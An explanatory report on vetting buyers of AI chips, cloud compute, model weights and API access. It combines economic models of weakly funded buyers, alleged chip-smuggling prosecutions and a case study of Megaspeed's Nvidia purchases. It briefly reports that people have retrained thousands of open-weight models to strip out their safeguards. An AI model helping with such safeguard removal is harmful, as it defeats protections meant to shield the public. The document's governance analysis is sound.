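# Safeguards on who may acquire frontier compute, model weights or access to AI models

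## What is sold and why the buyer matters

Safeguards on who may acquire advanced AI are tests that sellers, lenders and governments apply to buyers of AI chips, rented computing power, trained models or access to models. A capital test requires the buyer to show its own funds, a guarantee or insurance. An experience condition requires relevant past work, qualified staff or a clean record. Vetting checks who the buyer is, who owns or backs it and what it will do with the purchase. The most familiar form of vetting is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks must make on their account holders and which chip sellers and cloud companies have begun to copy.

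How much a test matters depends on what the buyer gets by passing. Developers train and run the most capable models on frontier compute, meaning the most advanced AI chips. A customer can buy those chips or rent time on them in someone else's data centre, which export officials call "remote access" because the customer never takes possession of the chips. A customer who wants a finished model can obtain its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and then run and alter it freely. Or the customer can buy API access, which means sending requests by code to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

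| What is sold | What the buyer can do with it | Can the seller see its use? | Can the buyer resell it? | Can the seller take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train and run any model; rent the chips to others | Hardly, after delivery | Yes, though law or contract may forbid it | Only by repossession or through a court |
| Rented computing power | Run its own code, including training | In outline: who pays, how much computing, roughly what kind | Yes, by sub-letting or by running a service on top | Yes, but the customer keeps any model it has trained |
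| Model weights | Run, copy and retrain the model; strip out its safeguards | No, once the buyer has downloaded them | Yes, at almost no cost per copy | No |
| API access | Send requests; sometimes retrain the model within set limits | Yes, request by request, where the developer keeps logs | Yes, by sharing an account or passing requests on | Yes, at once, though answers already given stay given |

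The last column has the most bearing on how careful a seller must be. A developer that hosts its own model has some time to correct a mistake about a customer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), such a host can watch usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models (models whose weights anyone may download) specifically to disable their safeguards.

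A licence gives a developer little control over model weights once others have them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence terms prohibited. The case is weaker evidence about a sale to one named buyer, because Meta had published its weights, while a seller can find a named buyer, who has something to lose if sued. But if that buyer's copy leaks, the seller has no more control over it than over published weights.

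Rented computing power is easier to supervise than model weights but harder to supervise than an API. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that cloud companies already hold enough billing and technical data to distinguish large-scale training from the everyday running of a model, and to measure how much computing each job uses. They cannot learn what data a customer trains on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data. They can cut a customer off at any moment, but this only prevents future use of their chips. The customer may already have downloaded a model trained on them, which nobody can then recall.

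Chips are roughly the reverse. The seller can no longer track them after delivery, which is partly why Heim and colleagues regard the cloud as a more precise and adaptable point of control than limits on hardware exports. But nobody can copy a chip, and its owner will still want spare parts, software support and the next generation.

The four categories are not sharply separated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes levels of access ranging from a chatbot application, to an API, to an API that allows fine-tuning (further training for the customer's own purpose), to full release. *Beyond the Binary* also describes research environments in which outsiders work with a model without access to the raw weights. A seller with doubts about a buyer can therefore often offer more limited access instead of refusing.

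### Who decides

Several parties may be able to block the same purchase. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, needs chips from Nvidia or a rival, servers to put them in, a building with power, often a loan and, in some countries, an export licence.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company sells chips in the order that customers place purchase orders, and never to the highest bidder. The one exception he gave was that Nvidia may serve another customer first if a customer's data centre is not ready, so even this account includes a test of the buyer's competence. Huang also said that the neoclouds Nvidia had helped to finance needed a business plan, expertise and some capabilities of their own. Patel asked how a neutral queue fits with Huang's remark that several neoclouds would not exist without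 Nvidia, and Huang answered that they had come to Nvidia for help. That explains the financing, but the queue still looks less neutral than he suggested.

Server makers also choose whom they sell to. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, tend to buy from contract manufacturers, while neoclouds, ordinary enterprises and government-backed projects go to branded makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Further along the supply chain, cloud providers choose their tenants and model developers choose their users.

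In 2026 lenders often decide who can acquire frontier compute. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a circular problem for new neoclouds. Lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy hyperscaler, or a guarantee from one. To win that contract the neocloud must show equity, and to raise equity it must show both the contract and a lender. Lenders also refuse deals for reasons unrelated to the borrower's skill or honesty. Bloomberg's *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* (2026) quotes the head of technology lending at a large European bank that is near its limit for the sector. It also mentions a hedge fund that turned down a data-centre deal because the firm under contract could leave after a three-month delay.

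Governments can forbid a sale or require the seller to check the buyer. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, posted a rule in November 2026 requiring chip exporters to find out whom their data-centre customers serve.

### Buyers with little capital or experience

Neoclouds are the most visible of these buyers. About 200 of them compete worldwide, and many began as cryptocurrency miners, according to Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade* (2026), which relays figures from The Economist. The five largest listed neoclouds, which are the stronger firms, took in about $18 billion over twelve months, owed about $61 billion in loans and together made no operating profit. SemiAnalysis found in an earlier guide that most emerging neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 chips or had not yet installed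 any.

Neoclouds' weakness comes as much from their business model as from their youth. CoreWeave, the largest, leases data-centre space for 15 years or more and sub-leases it for shorter periods, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* (2026). It must also equip each site before any tenant pays. ITPro's *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects eight in ten neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Some will merge and others will fail, and either way their chips and customer contracts will pass to owners the original seller never vetted.

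Buyers with weak credit also serve clients with weak credit. Argentum AI, a Chicago neocloud founded in 2025 with backing from Supermicro, was negotiating a $5 billion loan in October 2026 to buy chips for clients without investment-grade credit ratings, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI-Backed Argentum AI In Talks To Secure $5B To Finance Chip Buying* (2026). A chip seller in such a chain is exposed to the weak credit of both the neocloud and its clients, but deals directly only with the neocloud.

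Many AI start-ups have cash but lack a credit history and are unwilling to sign five-year contracts. Nishball and colleagues found that the few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals sometimes demanded up to the whole contract value upfront.

Universities, by contrast, have long records, known addresses and small budgets. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that large-scale computing often requires long contracts far beyond the budgets of most academics and many start-ups. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics who cannot get enough time on public supercomputers are turning to private providers.

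Small security teams, such as the two or three people who protect a hospital or a town council, usually want API access to a model that can find flaws in software, rather than chips. They may have no research record or legal department to help them apply.

### Why serve them at all

Chip makers have a commercial reason to sell to buyers without strong balance sheets, even though refusing them all would be the easiest policy to run. Nvidia's sales to customers other than the hyperscalers reached $40 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, up 138% in a year and roughly half of its data-centre business, according to SiliconANGLE. Most neoclouds, unlike hyperscalers, do not design their own chips. The analyst Daniel Newman, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'* (2026), called neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on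 large customers that will not build rival hardware.

Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia increased its financing of smaller cloud providers when it had a glut of components and hoped new customers would absorb the stock. The article's further claim that Nvidia faked a shortage is speculation. But the reported motive matters when judging a seller's test of its buyers, because a company with excess stock has a reason to pass buyers it would otherwise refuse.

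The public case for serving small buyers is that very few organisations would otherwise control most computing power. Several governments now pay to prevent this. Canada added C$700 million to a fund that helps firms pay for computing, bringing it to C$1 billion (Stan 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). The UK has promised to expand its public AI supercomputers twentyfold by 2030 (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). A US pilot programme has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024 (ExecutiveGov 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

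*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that parts of alignment work and of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) require the model's weights rather than API access. Some of the people best placed to find faults in a model therefore need its weights, the only product that a seller cannot take back.

Who gets access also matters for defence against cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at attacking software. Patel told Huang that the model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. Trusted-access programmes give such models to vetted users so that they can repair their systems first. A small hospital runs much the same software as a bank, but if only the bank qualifies, the hospital has to wait for someone else to find and fix the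 flaws in that software.

### Three questions about a buyer, and two ways to be wrong

Sellers often call a customer "qualified" or "trusted", but these words combine three questions that need different evidence: whether the buyer can pay, whether it can handle what it buys, and whether it is who it says it is.

The buyer must be able to pay for the whole life of the contract, including in a bad year. It must also be able to handle the product. A chip buyer needs a working data centre, a holder of weights has to keep the file from thieves, and an API user must at least guard its passwords and understand the answers it gets. The seller also needs to know whether the buyer is acting for a hidden principal, a party that funds or directs a purchase made in another's name. A related risk is diversion, the passing of goods or access to a user or use that the seller or the law did not approve.

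Credit markets already price the risk of non-payment separately from the risk of non-delivery. When Meta backed one of CoreWeave's contracts, CoreWeave borrowed at 5.9%, compared with about 5.0% on Meta's own bonds. Nishball and colleagues attribute the 0.9-percentage-point difference to the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. CoreWeave paid about 10% when it borrowed on its own credit. None of these rates is evidence of who controls a borrower or who ends up using its chips.

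Full prepayment shows that a buyer can pay but not whose money it is, and it can even make the buyer's identity harder to judge. A front company with a rich hidden principal can pay everything in advance, and a seller that looks only at the bank transfer will rank it above a university.

A test can admit a buyer who should be kept out (*wrongful admission*) or refuse one who should be let in (*wrongful refusal*). Which decisions count as errors depends on what the test is for. A neocloud that goes bankrupt was a wrongful admission for its lender, but an export-control agency may have no complaint if every chip stayed where it belonged. A buyer that pays on time but sends its chips on to a forbidden user is a wrongful admission for the agency, even though it is an ideal customer for the lender. Whoever designs a test should therefore write down which of the three questions it is meant to answer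 before counting its errors.

Wrongful refusals are harder to notice than wrongful admissions, because a bad admission may end in a default or a prosecution, while a refused start-up just goes elsewhere or closes. Nishball and colleagues argue that many small buyers want chips and can pay for them but have no credit rating to show a lender, so requiring a rating would regularly cause wrongful refusals. Their firm sells assessments of neoclouds to lenders and gains if lenders agree, but the prepayments that start-ups accept do suggest that these buyers can pay.

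A stricter threshold for approving buyers admits fewer bad buyers but refuses more legitimate ones, and only better evidence reduces both errors. How many of each error to expect depends on how rare bad buyers are. The right threshold also depends on what is being sold. A developer can close an API account the day it learns of abuse, but it cannot take back weights it has handed over, so the same doubt about a buyer can justify granting API access but refusing to provide weights.

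A seller or regulator has to understand how these sales go wrong before it can set the price and payment terms, decide what proof of funds and experience to require, vet the buyer, decide whether the weights may leave the developer's possession, and plan checks after the sale. The sections below cover these steps in that order.

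## How sales to weakly funded or inexperienced buyers go wrong

A sale to a buyer with little money or experience can go wrong in five ways. The buyer may gamble with a lender's money, or take too little care because it could not pay for the harm it might cause. It may overestimate what the product is worth. It may be a front for a hidden principal. Or it may be unable to guard and supervise what it has bought. These problems have different causes, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

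### Bidding with other people's money

Suppose a batch of chips costs 100 and is equally likely to end up worth 150 or 40. The average is 95, so a buyer that bears all its own losses expects to lose 5 and declines.

Now suppose a buyer has 10 of its own and an interest-free loan of 90, which it can settle by handing the chips to the lender. If the chips prove to be worth 150, it repays 90 and keeps 60, a gain of 50 on its own 10. If they prove to be worth 40, it hands them over and loses only its 10. Its expected gain is half of 50 minus half of 10, or 20. The lender gets back either 90 or 40, an average of 65, so it expects to lose 25. The purchase still loses 5 on average, but the lender now bears that loss and also pays for the buyer's expected gain of 20.

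This buyer will also outbid a more careful one. At a price P, it gains 150 − P in the good case and loses 10 in the bad case, so it profits on average at any price below 140, if the lender supplies the rest of the price on the same terms. A buyer with 30 of its own would stop at 120. A buyer with 55 or more would pay at most 95, because at that price the chips cover its loan even in the bad case and none of the loss falls on the lender.

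The gamble depends on someone, such as the lender, misjudging the risk or choosing to subsidise it. A lender that understood the odds would demand 140 back on its loan of 90, because an equal chance of receiving 140 or 40 averages 90. The buyer would then break even in the good case and lose 10 in the bad one, so it would decline.

Defaults after a US spectrum auction prompted Zheng (2001) to model competition among weakly funded buyers in *High Bids and Broke Winners*. In the model, each bidder knows only its own budget, makes one sealed bid, and borrows whatever it needs above its budget at a common rate. The item then turns out to be worth either a fixed sum or nothing. A winner that defaults loses its whole budget, so a bidder with a small budget has less to lose by defaulting. When credit is cheap enough, the poorest bidder therefore bids the most, offers more than the item is worth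 on average, and is the most likely to go bankrupt. When credit is expensive, the richest bidder tends to win.

A bidder that puts in an extra dollar of its own instead of borrowing it saves the interest on that dollar if the item proves valuable, but loses the dollar if the item proves worthless. These two effects balance when interest over the whole loan is about 11% if the chance of worthlessness is one in ten, and about 33% if it is one in four. Credit must therefore be more expensive for riskier items to keep the most weakly funded bidder from winning.

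Some sellers have reason to tolerate bids that risk bankrupting the buyer. *Bidding into the Red* (Board, 2007) showed that a seller who can recover the item at nearly full value after a bankruptcy prefers an auction with high prices and many bankruptcies, while one who would recover little prefers lower prices and fewer bankruptcies. In its numerical examples, letting the winner pay the second-highest bid instead of its own raised prices by 20% and the probability of bankruptcy by 5%. *Auctions with Limited Liability through Default or Resale* (Pagnozzi and Saral, 2018) adds that the seller may earn more from such bids even as the good goes to the wrong buyer.

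Huang says Nvidia does not auction its chips, so cheap credit should affect the size and timing of orders more than their price. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week* relays a report in The Information that Nvidia supports neoclouds with easier credit terms and $20 billion in leases, while industry executives expect only seven to ten of the several hundred neoclouds to survive. Zheng found that a seller in an auction can profit by lending below the market rate, because this raises every bid, but only if the rate stays high enough for the best-funded bidder to win.

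The debts of the five largest listed neoclouds quadrupled in a year, according to Dagens PS, and interest took about 25% of CoreWeave's revenue in its latest quarter. The Business Times reported that in October 2026 investors put the chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations above 60%. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market irrational. Heavy debt is weak evidence of gambling, because a loan against a signed contract with Microsoft carries much less uncertainty than the loan in the example. A stronger sign is that a buyer borrows to install chips without a committed tenant and would lose little of its own money if no tenant came.

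The safeguard is to make the buyer risk more of its own money, or to get a guarantee from an owner that has money. In the example, where the price is 100, the gamble is no longer profitable for the buyer once it must put in 50.

### Too little care

A buyer can repay every loan and still take risks at the expense of strangers. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident carrying $100,000 in liability the same as one carrying $30,000, since it loses everything either way.

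In the model, x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. An injurer with assets y, smaller than h, instead minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore spends too little on care, and nothing if its assets are low enough. It may also enter a risky business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

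Suppose a start-up worth $2 million holds model weights whose theft would cause $200 million of harm, and $500,000 of extra security would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The spending would reduce expected harm by $8 million. But the start-up can lose at most $2 million, so the security is worth only $80,000 to its owners, and they do not buy it. Their incentive is even weaker if victims might be unable to trace the harm to the theft, or if a court might not hold the start-up liable.

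A weakly funded buyer has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses it would never have had to pay. A seller can make insurance a condition of the sale, but this improves security only if the insurer can see how careful the buyer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, insurance may make security worse, because the insured buyer no longer risks even its own assets.

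Requiring minimum assets can also keep out people whose activity is worth more than the damage they can be expected to cause. For this reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that the best threshold is always below the full harm. In the earlier article's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but accidents are rare enough that the expected cost is about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would gladly pay the $100,000.

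A written standard of care can work where the threat of damages alone does not. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, so taking care only makes paying less likely. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it met the standard. Shavell showed that the negligence rule leads some injurers to take full care even when their assets are less than the harm they could cause. That result supports writing specific security measures into a contract for model weights instead of relying on a damages clause. Shavell also considered making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and using criminal penalties, the last of which can deter people who have no money to lose.

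The warning sign is a buyer that could cause far more harm than it stands to lose, even counting its insurance. The gap is widest when an established group puts the risky asset in a new subsidiary that owns nothing else.

### Overvaluation by newcomers

Some buyers overpay with their own money and regret it. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Thaler (1988) illustrates it with a jar of coins auctioned to a class of students. The average bid is usually well below the coins' value, but the winning bid usually exceeds it because the winner is the student who overestimated most.

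The mechanism requires a product that is worth roughly the same to every buyer and whose exact value nobody knows. Suppose five buyers estimate the value of the chips in the earlier example, which are worth 95 on average, at 75, 85, 95, 105 and 115. The estimates are right on average, but if each buyer bids its own estimate, the winner pays 115 and has an expected loss of 20. An experienced bidder knows that winning suggests its estimate was too high, so it bids below its estimate. It needs to bid even lower when there are more competitors, since the highest of fifty estimates is likely to be further off than the highest of five.

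A fixed price reduces the loss but doesn't remove the problem. At a price of 100, the buyers who estimated 105 and 115 place orders and the other three don't, so every sale goes to someone who was too optimistic. The same will happen to a seller that takes orders in sequence at list price. For neoclouds, the hard part is estimating a chip's hourly rental price in three or four years, when it will compete with newer chips.

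An overoptimistic buyer and one gambling with borrowed money can place identical orders, but they respond differently to a demand for a bigger deposit. The gambler withdraws or lowers its offer, while the optimist, who believes the chips are worth 115, will pay the whole 100 in cash. So a capital test does little for optimists, who need better information: rental prices from other data centres, an independent forecast, or a small first order from which they can learn what demand is like. Requiring experience may also help, and the experiments on bidders covered later bear on how much. The warning sign is a business plan that assumes rental prices and occupancy well above what comparable firms achieve and doesn't say what happens if they fall.

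How much a seller should care is less obvious. A newcomer that has paid in full bears the loss from a bad purchase itself. The purchase becomes a problem for others if the buyer borrowed to make it, or if the buyer later runs short of cash and skimps on security or rents to tenants it would once have refused.

### Fronting for a hidden principal

A buyer that the law or the seller would refuse has a reason to buy through another company. It needs an eligible company willing to make the purchase in its own name, and a seller that checks that company without asking who it is buying for.

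In one alleged American chip-smuggling case, anyone who compared the buyer's business with its order could have suspected a front company before the sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people who allegedly bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a property deal. Prosecutors say that 400 chips reached China before investigators stopped two further shipments. In FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the local US attorney asked "what in heaven's name" a realty company was doing with such exports.

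Payments can also reveal who a buyer is acting for. The defendants in the Florida case allegedly received $3.89 million by wire from China. According to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*, prosecutors in Texas traced more than $50 million in transfers from China to the company Hao Global and the man behind it. A seller may see only the buyer's own account, so it has to ask where the money in that account came from.

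In another case, Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) relays allegations that an American ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company and certified that they were not bound for China. The buyer then paid more than $20 million, about 12% of the price, which a test of its funds would have counted in its favour. Before a compliance review, the man asked the seller to copy two associates into the emails. The seller's staff noticed that one associate's company was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list.

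The signed certificate did not prevent this order from being placed. A false signature gives prosecutors a further charge but has no immediate consequence for a determined smuggler. Useful vetting involves identifying owners, funders and intended users, and speaking to the company that is supposed to receive the goods. After delivery, someone has to confirm that the goods are still there. The next section examines this issue, among others, in Megaspeed's purchases.

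### Inability to secure or supervise

In the last mechanism, a buyer wants to protect what it has bought and has the incentive to do so, but lacks the people, premises or skill. Unlike Shavell's injurers, who can buy more care but choose not to, a three-person start-up may be unable to afford the security needed to keep model weights from a foreign intelligence service, so threatening it with higher damages will not help.

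Chip sales often go wrong before the chips are in use, because the buyer has nowhere to run them. Microsoft withdrew from a UK data-centre deal with the neocloud Nscale after power constraints delayed the site, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Asianet Newsable. Idle chips earn nothing, which puts their owner under pressure to move or sell them. Once the chips are running, the owner has to supervise its tenants. If a neocloud cannot identify its tenants or their customers, a prohibited user can gain access to the chips without removing them from the data centre.

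A seller can check whether the buyer has a named person in charge of security, a site with power, a record of who may access the equipment or weights, and a believable plan for detecting theft. If these are missing, a seller that requires experience may refuse the sale, but a more limited deal is often better. A chip maker can deliver in stages as each data hall opens, and a developer can offer API access instead of weights.

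### Which problems arise with which product

Bidding with borrowed money is a risk only when a large sum is at stake, and overvaluation only when the buyer cannot easily reverse the purchase. Chip sales typically meet both conditions. Carelessness and weak security matter most for weights, because a single theft cannot be undone. Buyers can front for someone else in sales of chips, weights or model access.

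| Mechanism | Chips | Model weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding with other people's money | Strong: large loans, uncertain resale value | Only where the buyer borrows to pay a large licence fee | Hardly: the most at risk is usually an unpaid bill |
| Too little care | Moderate: harm depends on tenants and on where the chips go | Strong: harm can far exceed the holder's assets | Weaker: the developer keeps its own safeguards running |
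| Overvaluation | Strong: future rental prices are hard to forecast | Possible for a costly or exclusive licence | Little: the customer can try the model and stop |
| Fronting | Yes: goods pass through a company and across borders | Yes: one transfer is enough | Yes: a front can share its account or relay answers |
| Inability to secure or supervise | Needs a site, staff and control of tenants | Needs protection against skilled thieves | Mostly a matter of passwords and staff accounts |

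The financial risk of renting out computing power depends on the contract. A tenant that commits to five years of payments can gamble or overestimate much as a chip buyer can, and the neocloud bears the risk that a lender would. A tenant that pays by the hour poses almost no financial risk, but it can still be a front for someone else.

API access therefore needs little protection against a poor customer as such. A capital test for it would mainly keep out small users.

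### Is a rich or experienced buyer a safe one?

Wealth prevents gambling only if the wealthy party puts its own money at risk. Zheng's model does not cover bidders that set up a subsidiary to bid for them, although some of its results still hold if the bidder must commit to a budget beforehand. Big chip purchases often involve such separate companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* describes a reported plan in which about $12 billion of debt would pass through a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single deal, which would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to Elon Musk's xAI. This is ordinary finance and doesn't suggest bad faith, but a seller or lender dealing with such a vehicle should find out how much, if anything, its owners would have to pay if it failed.

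Liability gives even a wealthy buyer a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the value of its assets. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. A well-funded developer could be in the same position if its weights helped someone carry out an attack that caused more damage than the developer could pay for.

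Requiring buyers to be wealthy does not prevent fronting, where a buyer acts for a hidden principal, because the principal can supply the money. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are not caught, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. A rich hidden principal belongs to the second group because it could pay any fine, but no court can find or reach it.

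The largest American case is an indictment over $2.5 billion of orders that a South-East Asian company placed with the server maker Super Micro, according to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of the servers went to China, and that the defendants forged documents and set out dummy equipment for inspections. The South-East Asian company, an alleged front, accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

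The accused were not newcomers either. Wally Liaw co-founded Super Micro, was a senior vice president and sat on its board. He denies the charges, but Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor for the company, has pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) concerns the owner of a Californian technology company, and the alleged supplier in the Florida case ran an electronics firm. A rule exempting established firms would have exempted several of the accused, though prosecuted cases cannot show whether experienced traders divert chips more often than beginners.

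Experience should help more with overvaluation and security, since a firm that has run data centres knows what goes wrong in them. But experienced firms still face the uncertainty. Oracle expected a large Wisconsin site to be running by 2028, and a data-centre researcher quoted by The Business Times now thinks it will be 2029 at the earliest, a year before the related debt falls due. Experience also does nothing to discourage gambling with borrowed money, because an experienced firm stands to gain and lose the same amounts from the loan, and it may be better at finding a lender that underprices the risk.

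It can also be wrong to assume that a buyer without money or a track record is dangerous. A university laboratory that buys a few chips with grant money has no lender to pass losses to, and a hospital's security team with API access cannot leak the model's weights because it never receives them.

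## A worked case: Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips

Megaspeed International, a neocloud based in Singapore, ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia and the US government both checked the company while it was buying the hardware. Company registers, customs data and internal contracts that have since come to light can help show which checks would have raised an alarm, and how early.

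### From a games company's subsidiary to Nvidia's largest regional customer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore unit of the Chinese gaming group 7Road. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* traces its later history through Singapore's company register. In March 2023 the unit took the name Megaspeed and passed to Huang Le Limited, a company owned by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November 2023 it was sold to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company whose sole director is a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an Nvidia Cloud Partner, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

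Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* cites a report in The Information that Nvidia introduced Alice Huang to the Chinese technology group Alibaba in 2022 so that Alibaba could rent Nvidia hardware through her business. Later that year, the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China. After that, Chinese companies commonly rented chips in other Asian countries because they could no longer buy them.

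Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, which dates from July 2023, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed on 8 January 2024. Shilov notes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia* that by June Alice Huang had committed to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year, although she was little known in the AI or hardware industries. Customs records list Megaspeed's first Nvidia servers in the same month, 60 in Indonesia and 30 in Malaysia.

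The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

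Nvidia hardware kept reaching Megaspeed after the block. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* summarises a New York Times report that more than $800 million of hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, which probably includes the same chips. Nvidia says that its block is still in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. Those shipments could explain some of the deliveries, but they are unlikely to explain 17,544 chips in one month.

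On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its parent, four of its subsidiaries and Apex on the Entity List, its export blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them, which the department will normally refuse. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because it omits a clause covering foreign-made goods and most of the chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap would be limited to weaker chips and other equipment.

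### Whose money bought the chips

The first large payment on record came on 18 June 2024, when Apex, a customer, prepaid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million, more than 80 times the cash Megaspeed had held six months earlier. On the same day Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex in case it failed to meet its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The pledge gave Apex the kind of claim on the equipment that a lender, rather than a customer, would want.

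A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment worked as a deposit and was normal for neoclouds, which often wait for a committed customer before buying chips. This fairly describes how neoclouds operate, and it fits the timing, since Megaspeed's imports began within a week of the payment.

The amounts grew the following year. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of 110 internal contract records from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure what Megaspeed spent. One entry from March 2025 is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 systems. Another, for $1.52 billion, covers 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The summary also calls this a refundable deposit, but Reuters' main story, in AsiaOne's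 *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), calls it an order. Both entries amend the same agreement to supply computing power until March 2028, so adding them may count some money twice.

Each entry works out at about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, or $3.23 million each. Including another $136 million of associated components would raise that to $3.78 million. Apex's deposits were therefore about as large as the price of the hardware, whereas a landlord or cloud company might ask for several months' rent. This suggests that Apex funded the chips and Megaspeed put in little of its own money.

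This inference from prices could be wrong. The March systems may have been a cheaper or more expensive model than the ones ordered in July, and Reuters could not establish which transactions were completed. But Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies, so payments on this scale apparently took place.

Two other pairs of entries also suggest that Megaspeed bought hardware to match particular Apex contracts, unit by unit. Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, for $547 million. Apex also signed a $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of additional computing capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), due by the end of February 2026. That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules.

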